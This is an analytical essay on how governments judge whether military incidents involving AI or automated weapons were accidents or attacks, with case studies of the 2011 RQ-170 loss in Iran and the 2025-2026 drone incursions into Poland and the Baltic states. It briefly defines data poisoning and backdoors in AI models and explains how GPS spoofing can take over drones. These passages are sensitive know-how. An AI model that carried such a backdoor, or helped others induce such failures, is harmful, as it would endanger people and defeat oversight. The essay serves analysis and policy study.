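# Accident or attack? Ambiguity of intent in military incidents involving AI

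## Why an accident and an attack can look the same

Armed forces have used automation for decades in air defense, missile warning and guided weapons. They are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to aircraft, vehicles and vessels that can work with little human control. The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Such systems sometimes go wrong, so when one harms another country, that country's government has to judge whether anyone intended the harm. Its judgment can determine whether the incident leads to an apology or retaliation. Rivals such as the United States and China have reasons to disbelieve each other, so nobody may be able to make that judgment with confidence. If nobody can, it is an open question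 whether the rivals can still work together to prevent accidents.

Suppose that an uncrewed patrol boat with AI targeting software fires a missile at a rival's frigate, at night, in a disputed strait, and kills three sailors. An hour later the boat's owner announces a malfunction. The government that lost the sailors has at least five explanations to consider:

- a technical fault: the software took the frigate for a threat that was not there;
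- a human error: an operator loaded the settings for a live-fire exercise;
- an unauthorized act: a local commander wanted the shot, and the leadership had not approved it;
- an induced failure: a third country interfered with the boat so that it would fire;
- a deliberate act, which the owner ordered and now presents as a fault.

Technical faults and human errors are both *accidents*, meaning harm that no one in the responsible chain of command intended. An *unauthorized act* is one that someone intended but the state's leadership did not approve. An *induced failure* is a malfunction that an outside party caused on purpose, so it is an accident for the boat's owner but a deliberate act by whoever caused it. A government that ordered the shot and then blamed the software would be running a *deniable operation*, a deliberate act planned so that the state behind it can plausibly disown it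 or pass it off as an accident.

An outsider can induce a failure in several ways. *Jamming* drowns out a navigation or control signal so that the receiver loses it. *Spoofing* sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, which makes it report the wrong position or time. *Data poisoning* corrupts the data a model learns from, so that the model later misbehaves. Poisoning can also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

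An adversary might do this to get American forces out of a base rather than to start a war. In a June 2026 letter to US defense secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident could lead host countries to restrict or revoke American access to bases and airspace. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, one of his six questions was whether the Pentagon has assessed adversaries' efforts to cause or exploit such incidents in order to limit that access.

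Official vocabulary doesn't help much in telling these explanations apart. The Department of Defense uses the single word "failure" for human error, malfunctions and coding errors, and also for enemy cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys. That makes sense for people who build and test weapons, since they want the weapon to spare the wrong target whatever the cause of the trouble. For the victim it means that the sentence "our system failed" can be perfectly true and still leave open whether a programmer or a foreign intelligence service was responsible. (This wording dates from January 2023. President Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, with a deadline of early September 2026, as reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.)

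### What happened, who caused it, and what they meant

The victim's investigators have to answer three questions, each of which requires different evidence. They can often establish what happened from radar tracks, wreckage and recordings. To find out who or what caused it, they may also need the boat's software, its communications and some knowledge of who was transmitting nearby. To learn what the people responsible intended, they need evidence of orders, private messages and states of mind, nearly all of which the other side holds. *Attribution* means establishing who or what caused an incident, so a government can have complete attribution and still know very little about intent.

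On July 3, 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, gives this as an example of an automated system's error that the victim took for aggression. According to the essay, the ship's Aegis combat system identified the airliner as an attacking fighter, and the crew fired despite conflicting data. Aegis was automated, but it was not AI in the present sense of a system that learns from data. The US government insisted that the shootdown was an accident. Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre", and Iranian leaders still bring it up. The essay treats this as a problem of attribution, which seems to me the wrong word, because the dispute was over intent and nobody doubted which ship had fired.

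A government can intend an act without intending its consequences. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) distinguish two kinds of unwanted escalation. In *accidental escalation*, a state commits the escalatory act unintentionally, because of a malfunction, a human error or incomplete control over its forces. In *inadvertent escalation*, it commits the act on purpose but does not know that the act crosses the other side's red line. If a software fault launches the patrol boat's missile, the escalation is accidental. It is inadvertent if the owner sends the boat on a routine mission to shadow the frigate at 500 meters, unaware that the rival has privately decided to treat any armed drone within a kilometer as an attacker. Software testing would not prevent the second case, but communication between the two sides about the one-kilometer limit might. Diplomats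 call such communication a *confidence-building measure*, which is a usually voluntary step, such as notification or a hotline, meant to reduce misreading between rivals. *Accident cooperation* covers the agreements and habits by which rivals prevent, report and settle unintended incidents.

The phrase "incomplete control over its forces" classes unauthorized acts as accidental, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, likewise counts both mistaken and unauthorized actions as accidental escalation. This is reasonable from the leadership's point of view, but the victim has good reason to distinguish unauthorized acts from mistakes, because a person can be tried for an unauthorized act, whereas after a software fault there may only be a program to repair.

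Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, adds "catalytic" escalation, in which an outsider sets two rivals against each other. For example, a state's nuclear command systems might be hit by a false-flag cyber operation, disguised as someone else's work, which the victim mistakes for the opening of a rival's first strike. Johnson warns that these categories overlap, as they would if a third country had spoofed the patrol boat. That country would have acted deliberately, the boat's owner would have suffered an accident, and the frigate's government, if it retaliated, would be deliberately attacking the wrong state.

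Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and they write that accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation. This record is only partly reassuring, because it ends in 2019 and comes almost entirely from forces in which people picked the targets.

### What the victim can see

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. Melanie Sisson, one of the American participants, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In the first phase, initiation, either something fails or a government uses a system in a provocative or dangerous way. The second phase is the military platform's action, and the third is the effect, such as deaths or damage.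 The fourth is the response, which can range from local damage control to retaliation. The response may bring in more AI-enabled platforms, each of which can also fail or be used provocatively.

Sisson lists three types of technical failure and four types of government use that could start such a crisis. Applied to the patrol boat, they might look like this:

| Initiator in Sisson's scheme | A version with the patrol boat |
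| --- | --- |
| Technical failure: identifiable error in the AI model | Engineers later find mislabeled training images that led the model to confuse frigates with missile boats |
| Technical failure: unidentifiable error in the AI model | The model classes the frigate as a threat, and no one can find out why |
| Technical failure: unintentional signal distortion | A solar storm garbles the satellite signal, and the software places the frigate inside a practice range |
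| Government use: intentional disruption of function | The owner orders the boat to jam the frigate's radar |
| Government use: intentional destruction of function | The owner orders the missile launch |
| Government use: accidental or unauthorized disruption | An operator turns on the jammer by mistake or without permission |
| Government use: accidental or unauthorized destruction | An operator launches the missile by mistake or without permission |

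Five of these seven stories end with a missile hitting the frigate, and they look the same from its bridge. Sisson writes that states observe both failures and uses "as actions undertaken by AI-enabled military platforms." The stories differ only in the initiation phase, which takes place inside the other side's software and chain of command. The victim may not know that AI played a part. Colin Kahl, replying to Sisson in the same publication, points out that it is extremely hard to tell from the outside which drones or satellites carry AI software.

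Sisson's scheme puts accidental and unauthorized uses in the same category, although a person intended the unauthorized ones. A third country that spoofs the boat with an ordinary transmitter also does not fit well, because the scheme's government uses all involve AI-enabled platforms and the only signal distortion it lists is unintentional. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese participants, suggests classifying risks by who initiates them, with separate categories for governments, nonstate actors and technical flaws. Sun also wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling a failure from a hostile act, but does not explain in the reply how they would work.

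### What AI adds

The Vincennes case became a lasting dispute without any machine learning, so this problem predates AI. But AI does remove some of the evidence an honest owner could once rely on to show that an incident was an accident.

An accident can look like an attack partly because AI errors are hard to explain. Horowitz and colleagues cite an ordinary software fault that caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications as they crossed the international dateline in 2007. A fault with so clear a trigger is comparatively easy to explain to a skeptic. A neural network has no single line of code that makes it mistake a frigate for something else. Its behavior comes from a very large number of numerical settings acquired in training, and its own engineers may be unable to say which of them mattered. Sun proposes logging every case in which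 a system's decision diverges sharply from what its operators expected. Such a log would help show that a boat had behaved unexpectedly before, but it would not by itself explain why the boat fired.

Investigators usually try to reproduce a mechanical or software failure, but this may not work with a learned model. Its output can depend on the exact sensor readings, the software version and sometimes chance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that no one can guarantee that a probabilistic AI system will behave exactly as intended. An honest owner might rerun the engagement a thousand times without the boat firing, which would look to the rival like proof of a lie. Even if a rerun reproduced the fault, it would show only that the fault was possible, and a state planning a deniable operation could choose a weapon because it had a known fault.

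Horowitz and colleagues describe how automation tightens the coupling between the parts of a system, so that one action directly causes the next and a person has little time or opportunity to step in. If the boat detects, classifies and fires within seconds, no one ashore has time to notice the mistake, stop it or warn the frigate.

An uncrewed boat also has no crew to question or court-martial after an incident. When American Patriot air defense units shot down two friendly aircraft at the start of the Iraq War in 2003, Army investigators traced part of the cause to a culture of trusting the automation without question. They could learn this only because there were people to study. A complete electronic record could be better evidence than a crew's testimony, and the Department of Defense does require technologies and data sources that its own personnel can audit. But the boat's owner controls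 the record and could alter it. The owner may also refuse to show even a log that would clear it, because the log reveals how the weapon works. Kahl makes the general point that the transparency needed to build confidence can create security vulnerabilities and fears of espionage.

AI gives outsiders more places to interfere. Besides the navigation and control links that every drone has, they can target the training data and the model itself. SIPRI considers systems based on machine learning particularly susceptible to attacks that corrupt their output. This makes a claim of tampering more believable, whether it is true or a cover for a deliberate attack. Real evidence of tampering may not ease tensions either. CSET describes how leaders who discover that an AI system has been compromised could become unsure which of their critical capabilities still work, which could push them toward deliberate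 escalation if they already expect a war.

In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with US national security experts. The experts thought retaliation was more deserved when a rival's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed American troops than when an accident involved only human operators. This suggests that a state could prove an incident was an accident, blame the machine, and still face retaliation. Earlier wargames and surveys by Lin-Greenberg, summarized by The Forge, found that the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. The findings are compatible, since people may care less when a machine is destroyed but be less forgiving when a machine kills.

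Survey conditions differ greatly from those of a real crisis. Horowitz (2026) reviews AI's effect on strategic stability, meaning the absence of pressure on nuclear rivals to strike first, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and finds that the evidence needed to assess that effect empirically does not yet exist. Horowitz also notes that the known risks of AI could make leaders more cautious about how they use it.

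### How much a denial is worth

The frigate's government now has the owner's statement that the boat malfunctioned. How far should this change its mind? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to work it out:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if deliberate ÷ chance of the evidence if accidental)*

Suppose, for illustration, that the government initially sees a 20% chance that an incident was deliberate, or odds of 1 to 4. The alternative is an accident, which here includes induced failures, since the owner did not intend those either. Suppose also that owners say "it was a malfunction" after every accident and after 90% of deliberate acts, because silence would give them away. Hearing the statement multiplies the odds by 0.9, making them 0.9 to 4, and the probability of a deliberate act falls from 20% to about 18%.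 The statement is almost worthless as evidence, even if the owner is telling the truth.

Now suppose that the owner had radioed the frigate before the missile arrived: our boat has fired, we did not order it, take cover. Say that owners manage this in 50% of accidents and do it in 5% of deliberate attacks. The evidence is now ten times as likely after an accident as after an attack, the odds fall to 1 to 40, and the probability of a deliberate act drops to about 2.4%. The arithmetic is easier to follow in a hundred imaginary incidents, 20 of them deliberate:

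| What the victim observes | Deliberate acts that fit | Accidents that fit | Chance that it was deliberate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| A statement that it was a malfunction | 18 | 80 | about 18% |
| A warning before impact | 1 | 40 | about 2.4% |
| No warning before impact | 19 | 40 | about 32% |

Evidence of innocence counts only to the extent that a guilty state would be unlikely to supply it, usually because doing so would work against its aims. An attacker loses nothing by issuing a press statement. A warning before impact gives the frigate time to shoot down the missile, which could defeat an attempt to sink the ship. A state that only wanted to frighten the crew would lose much less by sending a warning, and might willingly do so. If 40% of deliberate acts came with a warning, the same radio call would leave the probability at about 17%, making it hardly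 better evidence than the press statement.

The starting odds also matter a great deal, but no one has reliable figures for them. Sisson notes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely any category of AI-powered crisis is, and Sun attributes this to a lack of data on real military AI failures. In practice a government will rely on its general opinion of the other side. If it begins 80% sure that the attack was deliberate, as it might in the middle of a crisis, the malfunction statement lowers that to 78% and the early warning lowers it to 29%. Even a 29% chance of a deliberate attack is enough for some leaders to act on.

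Machine speed weakens even this good evidence. The example assumed that owners manage to send a warning in half of all accidents, which requires someone to notice the launch while the missile is in the air. If the boat acts so fast that owners manage this in only 10% of accidents, a warning still lowers the probability of an attack from the original 20% to 11%. In the other 90% of accidents, the owner first hears of the shot when the frigate calls for help, and can then only say that it was a malfunction.

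## Iran's capture of an American drone in 2011

In late 2011, an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth spy drone built by Lockheed Martin, came down in Iran. The United States blamed a malfunction, while Iran boasted that it had brought the drone down on purpose. Neither government has published the evidence that would show whether the loss was an accident or a failure induced by Iran. People flew the drone over a radio link, with an autopilot for when the link failed. None of the accounts involves AI, but the case is relevant because Iran said it had used navigation spoofing, which threatens any drone that relies on satellite navigation.

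### What each side said

American operators lost contact with the drone on November 29, according to Government Executive's *Officials: Navigation system failure probable cause of drone crash* (2011). On December 4 Iran announced that it had downed the aircraft. The US-led military command in Afghanistan then said that operators had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan. In *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*, Martinez (2011) quotes the Pentagon spokesman John Kirby as ruling out "hostile activity of any kind."

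American officials argued that Iranian jamming of the drone's data link should have sent it home, because the drone was programmed to fly back to base if it lost the link (Dawn, 2011). This counts against jamming alone, but has much less force if Iran also used spoofing, which feeds false signals to the navigation system the drone needs to fly home.

On December 8 Iran showed the drone on television, nearly in one piece. Until then, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AP source Video shows lost drone* (2011), American officials and outside experts had been suggesting that Iran might have only scattered wreckage. The intact airframe seemed to strongly support Iran's account, but an accident could also explain it. The robotics expert Peter Singer said that a Sentinel without a link would circle or land by itself, though this does not quite match what officials told Dawn. In Reuters' *Pilot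 error may have caused Iran drone crash* (2011), a person familiar with the design said that the drone's aerodynamic shape made a catastrophic crash impossible once it was low enough. An official added that the drone had broken up and that Iran had apparently reassembled it for display.

The fullest version of Iran's account appeared a week later in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. According to the engineer, whom the newspaper did not name, Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. They then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran while its autopilot was steering it to its home base in Afghanistan. The engineer said the landing damaged the drone's underside because the two places differed in altitude by a few meters. Iran had covered the underside with banners when it showed the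 drone on camera.

This account is detailed and internally consistent. However, the engineer's stated job was to study the drone after its capture, and the article does not say that the engineer took part in the operation. Other Iranian officials claimed to have shot the drone down. In *Identical letters dated 8 December 2011*, Iran's Permanent Representative to the United Nations wrote only that the drone had met "prompt and forceful action" 250 kilometers inside the country. That phrase could equally describe a missile or a false signal.

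The American account changed more than Iran's did. The statement about western Afghanistan had implied that the drone strayed across the border after its operators lost control. By mid-December, officials had anonymously conceded that it was on a CIA surveillance mission over Iran, and President Obama had asked for it back. A magazine article that the CIA later released from its files says the government lied about who was responsible for the drone. The United States had in effect described two accidents, one to explain how the drone got into Iran and another to explain how it came down. The second explanation could still have been true, but Iran had little reason to believe it because the first was false.

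The second story also lacked a definite cause. Officials who had spoken of a technical malfunction told Reuters in December that they were also looking at pilot error. In January 2012 General Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, said the service now understood the crash but would not say what it had found, according to the Iran Times. After a ten-week CIA review, a former intelligence official told Fox News that one of the drone's three main data streams had probably begun to send its operator bad information, and that the operator might then have landed it in Iran by mistake. The reviewers did not have the aircraft and could not reproduce the malfunction. A congressional official was nevertheless certain that the problem was on the American side and that Iran had not interfered.

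### How a navigation receiver can be deceived

Each GPS satellite continuously broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver notes how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. Three exact distances would be enough to fix a position near the Earth's surface. But the receiver's cheap clock is always slightly wrong, and the error affects every measurement:

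*measured distance = true distance + speed of light × error of the receiver's clock*

The receiver therefore uses at least four satellites. This gives it four equations for four unknowns, namely its three coordinates and its clock error.

A spoofer broadcasts imitations of these signals with altered timing. Light travels about 300 meters in a microsecond, so a signal that seems to arrive a microsecond late adds 300 meters to the measured distance. If every signal is late by the same amount, the receiver treats the delay as a clock error and reports the right position but the wrong time. If the delays differ in a mutually consistent way, the receiver computes a false position. An ordinary receiver with one antenna cannot distinguish a signal sent from orbit from one sent from a nearby hill, and its output may show no sign of a fault.

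The civil GPS signal can be imitated because it is public, with no encryption or authentication, as members of Todd Humphreys's University of Texas group explain in Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*. The military signal is encrypted, so no one can generate a valid copy without the key.

Much of the technical dispute over Iran's claim is about how the drone navigated. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call the claim "highly questionable" because a CIA drone should have been steering by the military GPS signal. They also describe other experts' suggestion that Iran could have jammed the military signal and spoofed the civil one, if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civil GPS whenever it lost the military signal. Whether the RQ-170 had such a fallback is not public. Some American aeronautical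 engineers also objected that the drone steered mainly by inertial navigation, which works out position from the aircraft's own measured movements and needs no radio signal.

Other observers were less dismissive. A former US Navy electronic warfare specialist told The Christian Science Monitor that diverting a drone in this way was "certainly possible", though not easy. WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), which included an interview with Humphreys, said the feat was not implausible but much harder than Iran made it sound.

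### The Texas experiments

On June 19, 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, the Texas group tried to take over a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an unmodified helicopter drone that weighed about 10 pounds and was typical of those police forces used. It hovered about 60 feet above a basin while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 meters away.

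The drone's receiver accepted the false signals at once. When they indicated that the drone was rising, its autopilot corrected by flying down. This gave the team short-term control in all three dimensions, and in the last three demonstrations the team forced the drone sharply downward. A safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from drifting out of control.

This proved that false GPS signals can commandeer a civil drone in flight, but the conditions were much easier than Iran's would have been. The team attacked a civil receiver at short range. To control the drone, they also had to know its true position to within about a meter at every moment, which is simple with one's own drone in plain view and much harder with a stealth aircraft designed to avoid radar. Shepard and colleagues concluded that making a drone crash with a spoofer is not difficult, but fine control certainly is. The landing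 is therefore the hardest part of Iran's story to believe. In a future incident, a crash would be much easier to cause than a controlled landing, and it would look more like an accident.

There are also many possible culprits. Shepard and colleagues estimated in 2012 that more than 100 university researchers around the world could build a sophisticated spoofer from scratch within a year, so a victim of spoofing could not assume that only a major military power was capable of it.

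Kerns, Shepard and colleagues worked out the theory of capturing a drone with false GPS signals in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014). They count a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate its estimates of its position and velocity. They also separate overt spoofing, which makes no effort to hide, from covert spoofing, which tries to get past both the receiver's checks and the navigation software's comparison with other sensors. A captured drone could fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm. In their field test, they achieved capture and rudimentary control of a small helicopter drone, but its navigation errors then became unrecoverable and it crashed. Precise control was still a research problem in 2022, when *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* set out the obstacles to steering a drone entirely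 by false GPS signals without crashing it.

### Evidence that could separate a fault from spoofing

Investigators of a suspected spoofing incident would want several kinds of records. The last column of the table gives only the likely holder of each kind in the RQ-170 case, because neither government has said what the drone stored.

| Record | What would point to spoofing | Why it might not settle the matter | Likely holder in 2011 |
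| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw recording of the radio signals | Extra power, or traces of the genuine signal beneath the false one | Reflections off the ground and buildings can leave similar traces | Iran, if the drone stored one |
| Inertial sensor log | Measured movements that do not match the GPS track | Inertial sensors drift, so a slow deception can hide within their normal error | Iran |
| Altimeter, compass and other independent sensors | Several sensors agree with one another and disagree with GPS | A faulty GPS receiver produces the same pattern | Iran |
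| Data the drone sent to its operators | GPS positions that jump or drift while the link still works | The data stop when the link fails | United States |

The signal recording is the most valuable of these, because the other three show at most that the GPS position was wrong, which a broken receiver could also have caused. Researchers writing in GPS World tested a simple check on data recorded during a live spoofing attack. A receiver automatically adjusts its amplification to the strength of the incoming signal, and an unexpected change in that setting can reveal an additional transmitter. An investigator could apply the same check after a crash if the receiver had saved the setting. Shepard and colleagues caution that signal power measurements will usually miss a spoofer whose signal is only slightly stronger than those of the real satellites. Humphreys (2012, *Taking It to the House*)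 told a congressional subcommittee in July of that year that even the most effective defenses against spoofing are not foolproof.

Investigators also need each sensor's own readings, because the position a drone computes from all of them can be misleading. The Hornet Mini's only direct measurement of height came from an altimeter, and it ignored GPS height. But its software also used vertical speed from GPS to predict its next height, so the spoofer could make the drone descend by falsifying that speed. A log of computed positions alone would have mixed the false information with the true.

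Iran had the captured RQ-170, while the United States had the operators' data, the design documents and the other RQ-170s. Government Executive noted that although American officials saw no evidence of hacking, it was unclear how they would know. If the Iranian engineer's account is correct, they might well not have known, because the jamming came first and would have cut off their data before the drone began receiving false positions.

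The operators' data could have helped decide between the two accounts. If the drone descended while its operator was still in control, as in the theory reported by Fox News, the engineer's account is wrong. If the link failed at cruising altitude, the operator could not have landed the drone by mistake. The United States has not published the last minutes of that data. Iran said in April 2012 that it had recovered data from the drone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012). In 2013 it broadcast video that it attributed to the drone's camera, but it has not published a navigation log. Both countries had good reasons for secrecy, because a full account from the United States would have revealed weaknesses in a secret aircraft, and one from Iran would have helped the United States fix them.

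### Reasons to mislead on both sides

Iran, the alleged attacker, said it had brought the drone down deliberately, while the United States insisted the loss was an accident. This reverses the usual worry that an attacker will pass off a deliberate act as an accident. Each state had reasons to prefer its own account. Iran gained prestige by capturing one of the most advanced American drones, and may have discouraged the United States from sending another. A malfunction was embarrassing for the United States, but it meant that the remaining Sentinels were safe from Iranian spoofing and that there was no attack to respond to. Martinez reported that American officials considered going into Iran to recover the drone but decided against it.

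Iran's claim of credit and the American denial of interference are weak evidence of what happened, as an example using Bayes' rule shows. Suppose an outside observer starts with a 20% probability that Iran brought the drone down electronically. Suppose also that Iran would claim credit in 95% of cases where it had done so, and in 80% of cases where a drone had come down on its territory for another reason. Iran's claim then raises the probability to about 23%. If the United States would always deny interference after a malfunction and would deny it 90% of the time after a successful attack, its denial lowers the probability to about 21%.

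The American incentive may matter more to other countries than the Iranian one. An owner whose drone has been spoofed may prefer to report a malfunction, because admitting the spoofing would reveal a weakness that others could exploit. If such a drone then does damage in a third country, as it might when jamming or spoofing diverts military drones over Europe, the owner could truthfully deny intent while giving a false explanation of the cause. If the third country later discovers the false explanation, it may stop believing the denial as well.

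## Stray military drones over Poland and the Baltic states, 2025-2026

Russia and Ukraine launch long-range drones at each other almost every night, and both use jamming and spoofing to send the other side's drones off course. Some of the drones come down in countries that are not fighting. In September 2025 Russian drones flew into Poland, and the Polish government concluded that Russia had sent them there. From March 2026 Ukrainian drones flew into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, whose governments concluded that Ukraine had not intended this. AI is not known to have played a role in the Polish incursion, but it may have played one in an incident in Latvia.

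### The night of September 9-10, 2025

Poland counted 19 violations of its airspace over about seven hours, but counts of the drones differ. Prime Minister Donald Tusk spoke of 21, most of them from the direction of Belarus, Russia's ally, according to *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025). *Moscow’s Creeping Escalation* (Sydorenko, 2025) puts the figure at around 24. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. No casualties were reported. The debris that damaged a house near Lublin probably came from a NATO missile.

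Polish leaders said that the incursion was deliberate. The deputy foreign minister, Marcin Bosacki, told the UN Security Council that so many violations over so many hours could not be accidental. President Karol Nawrocki said that all the material available to the leadership supported this conclusion, and Germany's defense minister agreed that the incursion was deliberate.

Russia's military responded that it had planned no strikes on Polish territory, according to Meduza's *Poland’s unwanted visitors*. Russian officials also implied that the drones lacked the range to reach targets in Poland. The range claim is a poor defense because it would rule out an accident as well as an attack, and Polish authorities had found drone fragments at 16 locations.

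Pavel Muraveiko, chief of the Belarusian general staff, said that Russian and Ukrainian jamming had sent the drones astray. He said his forces had shot some of them down and had exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania. General Wiesław Kukuła, Poland's most senior officer, confirmed that Belarus had warned Poland about approaching drones.

NATO's top commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, said the alliance did not yet know whether the act was intentional, according to Newsday (2025). Secretary General Mark Rutte called it "reckless" whatever Russia had intended. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it unacceptable but left open whether Russia had meant to strike Poland, and President Trump avoided assigning responsibility.

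Poland invoked Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, under which any member can call for consultations. On September 12 NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an air defense mission for its eastern flank. The allies could agree on both steps without agreeing on Russia's intent, since better defenses are useful against both stray drones and deliberate probes.

### Weighing the evidence from Poland

"Deliberate" could mean an attack on Polish targets or a test of how NATO would react. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, suggested a test. The table shows how well each piece of evidence fits a test and how well it fits an accident.

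| Evidence | If Russia was testing NATO | If the drones strayed | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 violations in one night | Expected | Very unlikely from separate faults, plausible from shared jamming | Moderate support for a test |
| Debris deep inside Poland | Expected | Possible if the drones kept flying on false positions | Some support for a test |
| No explosives reported in the recovered drones | Expected | Expected of decoys | Almost nothing |
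| Polish SIM cards reported in similar drones | Useful for flights over Poland | Possible in drones meant for western Ukraine | Slight support for a test |
| Timing just before the Russian-Belarusian exercise Zapad | Plausible | Plausible, as Russia attacked Ukraine almost nightly | Very little |
| Drones with weak protection against jamming, and earlier strays | Plausible, as they are cheap to lose | Expected | Some support for an accident |
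| A warning from Belarus | Possible | Somewhat more likely | Slight support for an accident |

Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argued mainly from the number of drones. He said one or two might be a malfunction, but an accident involving 19 "defies imagination." His reasoning holds if the drones go astray independently of one another. Suppose Russia launches 400 drones in a night and each has a 1-in-200 chance of a fault that takes it into Poland. On average, two would enter Poland, and the chance of 19 or more doing so is less than one in a trillion.

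A jammer affects every vulnerable drone within its reach. If 60 drones pass through a jammed area and each has a one-in-three chance of ending up over Poland, 20 will do so on average. Belarusian officials blamed either jamming or mechanical faults, according to *Russia's drone incursions* (2025), a commentary from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. The number of drones over Poland makes separate mechanical faults very unlikely but does not rule out jamming. The number is still suspicious, because Russia had fired at least 35,698 attack drones at Ukraine since January, by an Associated Press count printed in Newsday, and no NATO country had previously suffered several incursions at once.

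It is harder to tell why the drones flew so far into Poland. They reached Elbląg, 60 kilometers from Gdańsk, and the area around Łódź in central Poland, according to FIIA. Withington said a jammed drone would either land or head back toward its starting point. A drone with inertial navigation could fly on, but Withington thought it would have gone deep into Poland only if Russia had given it a mission there.

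Another expert, Ash Alexander-Cooper of the counter-drone company Dedrone, pointed out that Russia now programs some drones to continue toward their targets when they lose the satellite signal. Such a drone could overshoot into Poland without having been sent there. If spoofing makes it calculate a position 200 kilometers east of its true one, and it then continues on its inertial sensors, it will end up about 200 kilometers west of its target. It is not publicly known whether these drones could navigate this way.

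Most of the identified debris came from Gerberas, cheap and usually unarmed drones that Russia uses mainly as decoys to overload Ukrainian air defenses. Meduza reports that Gerberas probably have basic satellite antennas, whereas the armed Geran drones that fly with them have antennas designed to resist interference. Heavy jamming could therefore divert the decoys and leave most of the armed drones on course. A group of unarmed drones over Poland is consistent with both jamming and a careful test. The lack of explosives is good evidence against an attempt to destroy something in Poland, but not against a test.

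Gerbera drones had strayed into Belarus, Lithuania and Latvia before, although never on this scale. The earlier cases show that an accident was physically possible, but they would also have made the Gerbera a convenient choice for a deniable operation.

The warning came from Belarus, which makes it weaker evidence of an accident than a warning from Russia would have been. Belarusian officers might not have known of a Russian plan, or might have wanted to avoid being associated with one. They also had a reason to appear helpful, since the United States was easing sanctions on Belarus at the time, as Sydorenko notes. And if Russia only wanted to see how NATO would react, giving Poland a few minutes' notice would not have prevented that.

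On the public evidence, a deliberate test looks somewhat more likely than an accident, but not by enough to justify the certainty of some ministers. Poland may have more evidence than it has made public. Its radar tracks could show whether the drones turned together at set points, which would suggest a programmed route, and the memory of a recovered Gerbera drone might contain that route. Neither Poland nor NATO appears to have published such data or an official technical finding on intent.

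### Ukrainian drones on the way to Russian ports

Ukraine has been attacking Russia's oil ports at Ust-Luga and Primorsk, near Estonia and Finland. The flight path from Ukraine runs along Latvia's eastern border (Hallam, 2026, *Latvia's PM resigns in fallout over stray Ukrainian drones*), so a small error can take a drone into NATO airspace. A stray drone had already fallen in Estonia in August 2025, two weeks before the Polish incursion. Estonia's security service thought that it was probably Ukrainian and that Russian jamming had diverted it (TWZ, 2025, *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War*).

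The incidents became frequent in March 2026. On March 23 a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania, probably during an attack on Primorsk, and on March 25 others crashed in Latvia and Estonia, where one hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis from the Warsaw research center OSW, attributes the crashes to likely Russian electronic warfare. On March 29 two more drones came down near Kouvola in Finland. Finnish authorities confirmed that at least one was Ukrainian, and Kyiv apologized, according to the Kyiv Independent (2026).

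In early December, Estonia's defense minister, Martin Herem, said that Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace 39 times that year, on 12 days, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Six drones fell in Estonia, including one that a Romanian fighter shot down on May 19. Most of the entries lasted only minutes.

Herem said the drones could have strayed because someone in Ukraine made an error in setting a route, because equipment failed, or because Russian air defenses diverted them electronically or by damaging them in flight. Herem saw no reason to doubt Ukraine's assurance that it had not planned routes through Estonia, because Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against nearby Russian targets in the same period. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than about 2% of them are known to have entered Estonia.

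The true share could be higher. Estonian radars detect objects below 100 meters only intermittently. The wreckage of one drone was found near Aakre on August 24, and nobody knows when that drone crossed the border. A government that cannot detect every low-flying drone has incomplete evidence for judging whether the flights form a pattern.

### Did Russia aim them?

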